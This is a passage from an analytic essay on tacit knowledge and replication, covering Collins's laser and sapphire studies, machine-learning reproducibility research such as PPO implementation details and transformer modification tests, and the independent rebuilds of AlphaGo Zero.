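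The number of attempts also limits what anyone can conclude. Collins mentions "several" failures from written sources without giving a figure. If five independent attempts each had a 45% chance of success, all five would still fail about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so five failures could not rule out a fairly good chance of success. The real attempts may not have been independent, since the groups were reading the same few articles. A laboratory that can telephone an expert also has little reason to keep working from the papers alone. Collins wrote that he could not rule out a laboratory building the laser from published sources.

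He also warned that the scientists he studied were not typical. Their field was so new that they had learned little of the necessary skill during their training, and much of that skill went into physical objects he could see and compare. He chose them partly because these features made tacit knowledge easier to observe. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) reported the same trouble with Russian measurements that Western physicists took about twenty years to repeat. But we can't infer from a study of one new device how often papers fall short in a mature field, where readers share more of the authors' training.

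The study also gives only limited support to the idea that know-how can protect a long lead. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were at most six months behind Origin in building a double-discharge laser, although the simpler pin-bar design seems not to have occurred to them. A less experienced group could lose that much time on the electrodes alone. Two or three companies were also selling TEA lasers by 1974, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own. Buying a laser was enough for a group that only needed the beam, though the group still could not have built the next version itself.

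## Later studies of tacit knowledge and the objections to them

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". In a passage quoted in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, he observed that we can recognize a familiar face among a million but usually can't say how. He also worked out that cyclists correct a lean by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the lean. They do this without knowing the rule, and nobody could ride by calculating it. According to Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Polanyi thought that scientists also depend on tacit knowledge, so their reports can explain only part of what they did and how they made their judgements.

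### How long a sapphire crystal rings

After the TEA laser, Collins studied the Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor, or Q, that Western physicists had taken twenty years to repeat. A crystal with a higher Q rings longer after something sets it vibrating. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, the vibration falls to half its size in about 0.22 × Q/f seconds.

Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University reported Qs of up to 400 million at room temperature. At 40,000 vibrations a second, roughly the frequency of the small crystals in these experiments, a vibration with that Q takes about 37 minutes to shrink to half its size. Physicists at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow wanted such a material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 50 million, at which the vibration halves in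 less than five minutes.

The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread, clamps the ends of the thread above it, and pumps the air out of the chamber. An electric field sets the crystal ringing and a laser tracks the decay. The crystal also loses energy to the thread, the clamp and the remaining air, and these losses add up:

1/Q measured = 1/Q of the crystal + 1/Q of the apparatus.

If a sapphire crystal with a Q of 400 million gives a reading of 50 million, the apparatus drains seven times as much energy as the crystal. Most of the skill is in reducing that drain.

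In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. A Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the group tried 20 different suspensions over three weeks without getting a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. He returned the next summer with another crystal, and in mid-June 1999, after a week's work, they measured a Q of more than 100 million.

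Checkhov hung his crystals from very short threads. The natural frequencies of a short thread are further apart, so they are less likely to match the crystal's and draw off its energy. He used fine Chinese silk where the Glasgow group had used steel piano wire. The clamp had to grip the thread sharply at the point of entry without cutting it. The thread also needed grease, either lard or skin grease, which Checkhov applied by running the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Too much grease let the crystal wobble, while too little made the thread stick and slip. Some people's skin was too dry. He also made his trial runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time. He would keep making tiny adjustments for days, whereas the Glasgow group would have accepted a repeated reading after a morning.

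Some of this was already in print in a book by Braginsky and two colleagues, which mentioned pork fat and included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread. But a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic, as the laser builders had done with the wire on their circuit diagram.

The Glasgow group got a similar Q from American-grown sapphire, so the Russians' success did not depend on special crystals, although some Western physicists had suspected it did. One member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. The twenty-year delay is weaker evidence for the role of tacit knowledge, because the Cold War kept the groups apart and many Western physicists doubted the result. Collins himself attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. In July 1999, an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication with tungsten wire,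 so a visit from Checkhov may have been very useful but not essential.

### Five kinds of missing knowledge

From this case, Collins drew up a list of five kinds of knowledge that personal contact can pass on.

| Kind | Why a reader doesn't get it | Example from the sapphire work |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The author hides it or the journal has no room for it | The poorer vacuum in trial runs |
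| Mismatched salience | Author and reader pay attention to different variables | The length of the thread |
| Ostensive | People have to see or feel it | How much grease is enough |
| Unrecognized | The author does it without knowing that it matters | Some aspects of the thread and clamp |
| Uncognized | People do it without knowing how, as when they form sentences in their own language | None, since both groups already shared the broad language of physics |

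The boundaries are loose, and Collins put several details under more than one heading. The seeding fault in SmolLM3 belongs under unrecognized knowledge.

Collins also listed four ways in which a difficult procedure becomes routine. Contact between scientists reveals details that had not been obvious, which deals with the first three kinds. Better science can explain an unrecognized detail, which authors can then include in their papers. A skill can also spread from person to person until most of the field has it, even though nobody can describe it. Finally, someone can build the skill into equipment so that users don't need it, as the companies that sold TEA lasers did.

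He suggested that researchers could help readers by reporting how many attempts a result first took and how many it still takes. A reader who expects success within three runs may give up, or accuse the researchers of error, when an expert would carry on to the thirteenth. Machine-learning researchers could report their trial runs in the same way, as Hugging Face did.

### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

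In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds by how hard it is to make explicit. Relational knowledge is what people could describe with some effort but haven't. Somatic knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Collective knowledge belongs to a community, and a person learns it by taking part. In a passage reproduced in Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says that a cyclist needs somatic knowledge to balance and collective knowledge to ride in traffic, where road users follow unspoken conventions.

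Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, applied the three kinds to machine learning when they designed AI agents that write code from papers. They distinguish them by what a reader needs besides the paper:

- For relational knowledge, the reader needs the code of the papers it cites. The authors may have reused a component from earlier work without describing it because they assumed their readers knew it.
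- Somatic knowledge comes from running the program and watching what happens, for example to judge from the training logs whether the code is correct.
- Collective knowledge comes from comparing many programs across the field, which reveals conventions such as the standard way to prepare a kind of data.

These definitions are practical, but they change what Collins meant. If a program can extract a convention from public code, the convention was already explicit, only scattered. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give an example closer to his original idea. In a 2014 study, gravitational-wave physicists explained how they had decided to ignore a fringe paper. They relied largely on tacit knowledge built up through conversations in closed groups of experts, and Collins and Thorne argue that language models cannot or do not currently have access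 to such conversations. A machine-learning equivalent would be knowing which published training tricks experienced researchers no longer bother to try. *The Relic Condition* (2026) similarly concludes that "scholar-bots" built from academics' publications recover mainly relational knowledge. Still, if access is the main obstacle, a laboratory could reduce it by recording its own discussions.

Other scholars dispute the categories. Taber objects that relational knowledge isn't tacit for anyone, because one person knows it explicitly and the other doesn't know it. He also doubts that collective knowledge must stay tacit. If people can detect the cues that guide their behavior, he argues, somebody could in principle write those cues into a program. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) argues that Collins uses evidence about interaction between people to support a claim about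 knowledge held by a group. The distinction matters for AI laboratories because a rival may need to hire only a few engineers if each one learned the skill from colleagues but now carries it individually.

### Skill that disappears with its owners

A community can also lose its tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that designing a nuclear weapon depends on judgement that designers pass on in person. If design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation, that judgement would be lost even though the documents survived. A country that wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent part of the design, so in this qualified sense nuclear weapons would have been uninvented. MacKenzie and Spinardi also wrote in The Independent that the Manhattan Project's physicists had underestimated the work of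 designing a bomb. The physicists expected the difficulty to lie in producing the plutonium or enriched uranium, but Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff to turn the material into a bomb.

People may keep their judgement after they stop the work that usually exercises it, if they can test it in some other way. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that managers at the American weapons laboratories think simulations and smaller experiments can now do for their scientists' judgement what nuclear tests once did, though others contest this. AI researchers can test their judgement more easily, since they can learn from small training runs within days whether they were right. They are more likely to lose a skill because a team leaves than through lack of practice.

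### Too expensive to write down

Economists tend to treat writing knowledge down as a choice with costs and benefits. On this view, some knowledge that looks tacit may simply not have been worth the cost of writing down. Cowan and Foray (1997), in *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, divided the work of writing knowledge down into building a model of the task, creating a language for it, and writing the message. They thought that new technology was generally making this work cheaper. Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, offered a "skeptical economist's guide" to tacit knowledge, which re-examined how economists had come to use the term.

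Suppose documenting a method takes $20,000 worth of an engineer's time and saves each reader $5,000. The savings exceed the cost once there are more than four readers. A large AI laboratory could easily have that many on its own staff, but it gains nothing when an outsider saves $5,000 and may lose something if the outsider is a rival. It would therefore document the method internally and leave it out of the paper. The omission looks just like tacit knowledge to the outsider, but the knowledge is written down and concealed, and anyone who got hold of the document could copy it quickly.

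The cost-benefit argument works best for details whose importance somebody already understands. Nobody could have judged whether the seeding of SmolLM3's processors was worth documenting until the team found the fault. In Cowan and Foray's terms, the team did not yet have the model. The sapphire work also lacked a language, since physicists have no units for how carefully someone adjusts a clamp. *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* discusses why company projects to record what staff know often disappoint or quickly fall into disuse.

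Another objection is that difficult procedures become routine anyway. Collins agrees, but points out that as long as a science develops, new experiments keep passing through a stage in which nobody fully understands them. A laboratory's lead depends on how long that stage lasts. If rivals need a year to master each new method and the leader keeps producing new ones at a steady pace, the leader stays about a year ahead, however easy the old methods become.

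Researchers can copy a program exactly, unlike the lasers that Collins's physicists worked with. This is a good reason to expect tacit knowledge to matter less in machine learning when researchers release everything. But companies at the frontier seldom do, and an exact copy only repeats the old run. Someone who wants a larger model, or has different processors, must change the program and then judge whether the new version is working. Li and colleagues likewise treat some decisions as impossible to settle without running the new code, even when the programmer has the code of related papers.

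### When a failed copy discredits the original

All these arguments assume that the original result was real. When an attempt to replicate a disputed result fails, scientists may be unable to tell whether the replication or the original was at fault. To find out whether an effect exists, they need a competent experiment. They would normally judge an experiment competent if it gave the right answer, but they disagree about what the right answer is. Collins calls this loop the experimenters' regress. In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans say that scientists escape it by judging each other's skill and trustworthiness. Once enough of them agree, they simultaneously settle which theory is correct, which experiments count and who has the necessary skill.

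In the sapphire case, people already had good reason to believe the high readings, because a bad suspension easily makes Q look too low and few mistakes make it look too high. Trust still mattered when Checkhov said his first crystal had been a poor one after all. A suspicious physicist could have taken this as an excuse, but the Glasgow group had watched him work, so they believed him and kept trying.

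Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, sees a tension between the realism behind Collins's idea of tacit knowledge and the constructivism in his other work, which treats scientific facts as settled among scientists. Anyone who explains a failed replication by missing skill assumes that the original result was right, so the failure can't be evidence for both the result and the missing skill.

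A clear test of success breaks the loop if everyone accepts the test in advance and a faulty copy is unlikely to pass it by accident. A TEA laser passes such a test if it makes the wall smoke, and a Go program passes one if it keeps beating strong players. Success then proves that the result is possible and that this team can produce it. Failure is still ambiguous, but once several independent teams have succeeded, a flaw in the copy becomes a much more likely explanation.

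Many machine-learning papers make claims that are harder to check, such as that a new optimizer needs 10% less compute than the old one. If a second team finds no saving, the authors can say the team tuned the new optimizer badly, and the team can reply that the authors tuned the old one badly. Both sides may agree on how to measure the loss and still disagree about what counts as competent tuning. Rerunning the authors' code would show whether they reported their numbers correctly, but it would also repeat any unfairness in the comparison.

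*Replication after Collins* (2025), an ethnography of replication in psychology, found that researchers who repeat a study have to think about what should count as the same experiment and the same result. Machine-learning researchers could settle part of this in advance by agreeing on the range of settings and the number of trial runs for each optimizer.

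## Published improvements that vanish when others reimplement them

Since 2017, several groups have compared machine-learning methods on more equal terms, for example by using the same data, tuning each method with equal effort or repeating each run. Many of the published improvements they tested shrank or disappeared.

A published gain can vanish on reimplementation for three reasons. It may have been noise, in which case the original researchers would probably not get it again either. They may have tuned the new method harder than the baseline. Or the gain may depend on a detail the paper leaves out. Only the last two explanations involve know-how, since another team could well lack skill at tuning or not know the missing detail.

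### Lucky runs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much that a standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016, which researchers would normally take as good evidence that the groups had used different methods.

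There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some splits will look lopsided by chance. The experiment therefore shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often they do. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper on reinforcement learning with neural networks that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer. Some researchers also ran several trials and reported only the best ones.

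Picking the best run creates a false gain of a predictable size. Suppose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Researchers try a new method fifty times, with small changes that make no real difference, and run an equally good baseline once. A single run has about a 2.3% chance of landing a full point above the average. The chance that at least one of fifty does so is 1 − 0.9772⁵⁰ ≈ 68%. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of fifty lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so

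expected false gain ≈ 2.25 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 points.

Most of the luck in picking the best score comes from the first few tries. The best of five tries is about 0.6 points too high, and the best of a thousand only 1.6. Giving the baseline even ten tries would cut the expected false gain from 1.1 points to about 0.35.

Testing the winning model on new questions removes only the luck that came from the old questions. The training run also happened to produce a better model, which will do well on the new test too. Only training again with new seeds will show that the method is no better than the baseline.

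In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Melis, Dyer and Blunsom of DeepMind used an automatic tuner to search for good settings, which took about 1,500 trials for one model, and then retrained the winners with new seeds. The winners had originally scored about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. Luck alone would give the best of four equally good settings roughly that advantage, and would give the best of 1,500 more than three standard deviations. Most of the 1,500 settings were probably worse than the winner, so only a few could have overtaken it by luck.

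### Poorly tuned baselines

Melis and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether newer language model designs had really overtaken the LSTM, a type of network from 1997. They compared it with the Recurrent Highway Network, which people had designed, and NAS, which came from an automated search. They measured perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

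The table gives results on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, for models of similar size.

| Design | Earlier published perplexity | After Melis and colleagues tuned it |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

All three improved, but the LSTM improved most, moving from last place to first. It led NAS by 1.4, and Melis and colleagues considered a gap of 1.0 too large to be noise. They thought the highway network had gained less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which is hard to avoid while developing a new design. On a third dataset the LSTM and the highway network were about equal, and neither matched the best published score, probably because Melis and colleagues stopped training much earlier.

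The new designs' advantage in the original comparisons therefore came largely from tuning. A researcher who copied one of these designs would have gained less than one who learned to tune an LSTM. Copying the tuned settings was also less useful than knowing how to find them. With the settings that worked best on the Penn Treebank, a small LSTM reached a perplexity of 83.2 on another dataset, Wikitext-2. Retuning it on Wikitext-2 lowered the perplexity to 69.1.

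In this case, compute could replace much of the skill. The researchers chose which six or seven settings to search, and the tuner searched for good values. Trying five values of each of six settings would have taken 5⁶ = 15,625 trials (Melis and colleagues wrote "nearly 8000" because they calculated 6⁵ instead), so 1,500 was fairly few. But these models were small. Nobody could afford 1,500 full-size trials of a frontier model, so a laboratory that can guess good settings has more of an advantage there.

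A badly tuned baseline can also mislead a field for years. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, studied methods that teach a network to place similar images close together, which is useful for image search. The methods differ mainly in their loss function. The oldest one they tested, the contrastive loss from 2006, pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. Many later papers claimed improvements of more than 100% over it.

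Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 loss functions on the same network. For each one, they ran 50 rounds of automated search for settings, then trained the network ten times with the best settings. On a set of bird photographs, the nearest image was of the right species 68.1% of the time with the contrastive loss, and none of the newer methods did better. On photographs of cars, the best method scored 85.5% against 81.8% for the contrastive loss, and on shopping products 76.2% against 73.1%. These were real improvements, but the relative gain was closer to 4% than 100%. Both winning methods came from face recognition, a neighbouring field, and metric-learning papers had consistently left out its loss functions.

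Some of the old method's low scores seem to have come from a 2016 paper that used only half as many pairs as images in each batch, or 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32. Later authors mostly cited the low scores and didn't run the old method themselves. They also compared methods that used different networks. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50, while the competing methods used the older GoogleNet. Before any training on the bird photographs, ResNet50 scored 48.7% on them and GoogleNet 41.1%. Most researchers in the field also chose their settings, and often when to stop training, by looking at the test scores, which introduced the selection effect.

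The same problem affects optimizers for pretraining language models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen and colleagues found that the speed-ups claimed for newer optimizers shrink when the older ones are tuned fairly, and shrink further as models grow. A laboratory that already tunes AdamW well would therefore gain less from a new optimizer than its inventors' comparison suggests. The result fits Hugging Face's decision to return from Muon to AdamW for SmolLM3.

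### Details found only in the code

Some gains are real but come from something the paper barely mentions. OpenAI's PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that was meant to refine an older one called TRPO. Both train a policy, a network that gives each possible action a probability. The policy learns from actions that its previous version took, so a large change makes those actions a poor guide. TRPO limits the average distance between the old and new probabilities. PPO uses a simpler method called clipping. For each action it calculates

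ρ = new probability / old probability,

and it removes the incentive to push ρ outside a narrow range around 1.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found nine further details in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper hardly described or left out (*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, 2020). For example, the code divided rewards by a running measure of their spread and used a special scheme to set the starting weights. TRPO lacked these details in the usual comparisons, although most of them would work with either algorithm. Engstrom and colleagues therefore tested both algorithms with and without them on three simulated robots, training at least 80 agents for each average.

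| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without the details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

The full version of PPO outscores plain TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d. But when neither method uses the extra implementation details, PPO scores slightly lower than TRPO on Walker2d and only about 100 points higher on Hopper and Humanoid. TRPO with the details beat the full PPO on Humanoid, though that result needs some caution because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details for TRPO, and added one of their own, but used a standard set for PPO.

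Engstrom and colleagues also removed the clipping from PPO but kept some of the details, and this version scored higher than plain PPO on all three robots. One reason is that clipping restrains the policy less than its inventors intended. At the start of each round of updates, the old and new policies are identical, so ρ is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. That step alone can move the policy well outside the range, and in their Humanoid runs the largest values of ρ consistently exceeded the limit.

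A team working only from a description of clipping would probably have ended up with something like plain PPO, with no way to tell which detail was missing. To find out which details mattered, Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four of them, with five seeds and a separate learning-rate search for each combination. Testing all nine would have required 512 combinations, which was too many to run. Three of the four they tested were necessary for the highest scores.

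OpenAI had published its code, so anyone who reran it got the details automatically. A company that withholds its code also withholds many details like these, and its own engineers may not know which ones matter. Researchers have since disagreed similarly about the source of gains in reasoning models.

Henderson and colleagues had already found that the choice of code greatly affected results. They ran three public versions of TRPO with the same settings, and the average scores on HalfCheetah were 1,939, 834 and 205. The version that did worst there did best on the Hopper robot, so it was not simply broken. A researcher who needed a baseline could have used any of the three and accurately reported it as TRPO.

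Authors sometimes omit a detail they know matters. Musgrave and colleagues describe a 2019 metric-learning paper whose official code keeps the network's normalization layers fixed during training. The authors explain in the code that this adds two points on the bird photographs, which is more than the gap between many competing methods, but they don't mention it in the paper.

### Changes to the transformer

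By 2021, researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the transformer, but the best-known language models used few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues reimplemented more than 40 of these changes in one Google codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They used a baseline with 223 million parameters and kept most training settings the same. Most changes did not improve the results much.

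The Transformer modifications that helped in Narang and colleagues' tests were mostly small, such as a different activation function (the simple formula applied to each number inside a layer), or they added parameters or made the model slower. Others, namely mixture of experts, Switch Transformer and Synthesizer, came from the same codebase used for the tests. Narang and colleagues suggested that gains may depend strongly on implementation details, which would favour methods tested in the codebase they came from.

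The evidence for this home advantage is weaker than it seems. Mixture of experts and Switch Transformer also add many parameters, which could explain their success in any codebase. That leaves Synthesizer as the clearest case. The team also included William Fedus, Yi Tay and Noam Shazeer, who had worked on these methods, so their experience may have helped as much as the software did.

To check for mistakes, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the new code. Six replied, all saying it was correct. This makes simple misreadings unlikely for those six techniques, and if the gains depended on some missing detail, the inventors didn't notice it was missing.

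Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer changes and larger models. They tested 19 modifications, though they count 20 by including the unchanged baseline. Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 23 billion tokens. The main measure was the average score on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Three baseline runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points.

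By the usual standard of two standard deviations, six changes helped, six hurt and seven made no clear difference. But 19 separate tests at the 5% level have a 1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62% chance of producing at least one false alarm even if no change has any effect. After Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, only two gains remained. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, added 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which moves some of the model's normalization steps, added 0.7.

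Three runs give only a rough estimate of noise. Allowing for that, chance would produce a gap as large as HybridNorm's about one time in nine, even before correcting for the number of methods. Zhao and colleagues then trained HybridNorm at 3 billion parameters with three different seeds, and every run broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500. They blame a known weakness of this kind of normalization, which lets signals in deeper networks grow too large.

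At 3 billion parameters, the other candidates did better than the paper's title suggests. Seven changes that had scored above the baseline at the smaller size completed training, and all seven beat the larger baseline too, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Zhao and colleagues ran that baseline only once, so an unlucky run would have made all seven look better than they were. But if the noise was similar to that in the smaller models, the baseline run would have had to fall more than four standard deviations below average to explain even the smallest gain. Several of these changes probably do help, including some that missed the strict threshold at 1.2 billion.

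Neither team did much tuning for individual methods, so some of the changes may have failed only because the shared settings didn't suit them. Narang and colleagues tested this possibility with the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its loss was 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the baseline, so they tried 25 other configurations. According to Zhao and colleagues, 23 of these still did worse. This makes poor settings a less likely explanation for the Universal Transformer's result but doesn't rule them out for the other changes.

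One of Zhao and colleagues' failures is weak evidence for a different reason: they tested a somewhat different method from the published one. HyperConnections gives a model several parallel channels between layers. The original version also mixes the inputs to each layer, but the shared codebase had no way to do this, so they built a version that works only on the outputs. That version scored two points below the baseline and broke down at the larger size.

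A team that looks only at the loss can also miss a failure. Replacing the usual attention formula with sigmoid attention raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points.

A laboratory that has run comparisons like these knows which published ideas to ignore, but at this scale that knowledge takes little compute to acquire. The 20 smaller models took about 16 hours each on eight processors, a total of 2,560 processor-hours, which is under 2% of the processor time Hugging Face used on ablations and debugging for SmolLM3. Checking which changes remain stable in a frontier model would take far more compute.

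The successful changes also tend to spread. Narang and colleagues found that the new activation function SwiGLU and a simpler form of normalization called RMSNorm both helped. Five years later, Zhao and colleagues included both in their baseline, which they describe as standard across several families of open models. An improvement that works reliably in other people's code may therefore be valuable without giving its inventor a lasting lead.

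### Working from the paper alone

Most of these studies compared selected methods, so they don't show how often an ordinary paper is enough to reproduce its result. Raff (2019) covered a much wider range in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, attempting to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 and analysing which features of a paper were associated with success. He did not look at the authors' code even when it was available, because it might have led him to fill gaps in the paper. However, the outcome also depends on who attempts the implementation, since an experienced researcher can often guess a missing setting that would stop a beginner.

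Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, cite a survey by Gundersen and Kjensmo of 400 papers from two major AI conferences. None of the papers documented everything needed to reproduce its results, and they typically documented only 20–30% of the necessary variables. Many of the missing variables may have been conventional choices or ones that made little difference, so the survey doesn't show that 70–80% of each method was secret.

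Releasing code would avoid much of this guesswork, but only if the code works. Keita and Homan also cite a study by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 machine-learning papers from four leading computer-security conferences. Only 40% came with code or other materials, and 44% of those ran successfully, so about 18% of the papers had materials that ran. The figures may differ at AI conferences. Keita and Homan also have an interest in making the situation look bad, because they are promoting their own tool for verifying results.

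The security conferences had set up committees to check authors' code, but Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in how often authors shared code or how often it worked. These committees mainly check that code is complete and usable, so even code that runs may not give the published numbers. An outsider may therefore have the authors' code and still need their help to get the result.

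## Rebuilding AlphaGo Zero without DeepMind's code

In October 2017, DeepMind published a description of AlphaGo Zero, a program that had learned to play the board game Go better than any human without studying human games. DeepMind released neither the code nor the trained network, but a volunteer project, a Facebook team, a group of Go enthusiasts using Google's chips and a researcher at a trading firm built very strong programs by the same method.

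### How the program teaches itself

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a single neural network whose input is the current position and the seven before it. The network outputs a probability for each of 362 moves (361 points and a pass) and a value v between −1 and 1, where 1 means the player to move is certain to win. The network's parameters are random at first, so both outputs are initially useless.

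Before each move, the program runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game. From the current position, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N).

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through a move, P is the probability the network gives that move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The total is the number of visits to all the moves from that position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates Q for every move that led there. AlphaGo Zero did this 1,600 times for each move it played.

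Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has made 100 visits. A favoured move with P = 0.5, 60 visits and Q = 0.1 scores 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.5 × 10/61 ≈ 0.22. A less obvious move with P = 0.1, four visits and Q = 0 scores 1.5 × 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.30, so the search tries it next. Moves that keep turning out well end up with most of the visits, and the program uses the visit counts to choose what to play.

The program plays both sides until the game ends. Each position then becomes a training example with two targets: π, the share of visits that each move received, and z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training reduces

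(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where p is the network's probability for each move, plus a small penalty on large parameters. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually better than the network's own. As the network learns to imitate them, the next search starts from better guesses.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run took three days and 4.9 million games. The resulting program won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind then trained a network twice as deep for 40 days on 29 million games. In December 2017, it described AlphaZero, a simpler version that also learned chess and shogi. AlphaGo Zero had adopted a new network only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best, and AlphaZero dropped this test. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play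 with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

### Missing settings that were easy to find

Silver and colleagues described the network layer by layer and gave the batch size, the learning-rate schedule, the amount of random noise in the search and the rule for resigning lost games. They wrote that an automatic tuner had chosen the search settings, but they did not give the values, even for c, the constant that controls exploration. They also left out how many processors generated the games. The only datasets they listed were collections of human games for testing. Tian summed this up as "Impressive Results, No code, No model" in *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, a set of slides about Facebook's rebuild.

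In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) compared DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers with their own program and marked missing details with question marks. Neither paper gave the search's exploration constant, c, or the size of the virtual loss, a temporary penalty that stops parallel searches from all following the same path. The AlphaZero paper also omitted the number of recent games used for training, so the Facebook team used AlphaGo Zero's figure of 500,000.

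The team then tested its guesses. In short training runs, a c of 1.5 clearly did better than 0.5 or 5. With a virtual loss of 0.5, the program played about as well as with the default of 1, but with 0.1 it won only 22% of its games against the default. The engineers behind Minigo, another of the rebuilds, saw no real difference between values of c from 0.8 to 2. These settings were therefore like the independent ones in the earlier example of twelve open choices, because a team could find an acceptable value in a few trials if it had the computing power to run them.

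### Four rebuilds

The table compares the projects' main runs. Most of the figures come from Tian and colleagues, the workshop paper *Minigo* (2019), and Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced KataGo. TPUs are Google's AI chips, and the other processors are Nvidia V100s.

| Project | Dates | Main run | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Public code from October 2017 | Volunteers' computers, for more than a year | Later networks stronger than ELF OpenGo |
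| ELF OpenGo | First release May 2018, retrained version February 2019 | 2,000 processors for self-play, 16 days, 20 million games | Early version won 20–0 against top professionals |
| Minigo | First run November 2017, paper 2019 | 800 TPUs, ten days | Even with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo |
| KataGo | First paper 2019 | At most 28 processors, 19 days, 4.2 million games | Won about 60% of games against ELF OpenGo |

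People were discussing DeepMind's paper on 18 October 2017 in a MetaFilter thread, *I, for one, welcome our new robot Go masters* (2017). Leela Zero's code repository dates from six days later, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Leela Zero's creator, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, had already written Leela, a strong Go program. The introduction to Leela Zero's code describes it as a "fairly faithful reimplementation" but says that recomputing DeepMind's network would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware. The project therefore asked the public to help generate games.

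Wu reports that bugs slowed the first 10–15% of Leela Zero's training. The project later added games from ELF OpenGo's stronger networks to its training data, which probably sped up its learning. Leela Zero's final network also had twice as many layers as ELF OpenGo's, so its higher strength doesn't mean it trained more efficiently.

Facebook started its project in early 2018. Tian and Zitnick (2018) announced the code and a trained network in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* on 2 May, less than seven months after DeepMind's paper. The program had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, playing five against each. It took up to 50 seconds a move, and the humans had no time limit. A program with at most an 86% chance of winning each game would win all 20 less than 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.049). It also beat the April 2018 version of Leela Zero by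 980 games to 18.

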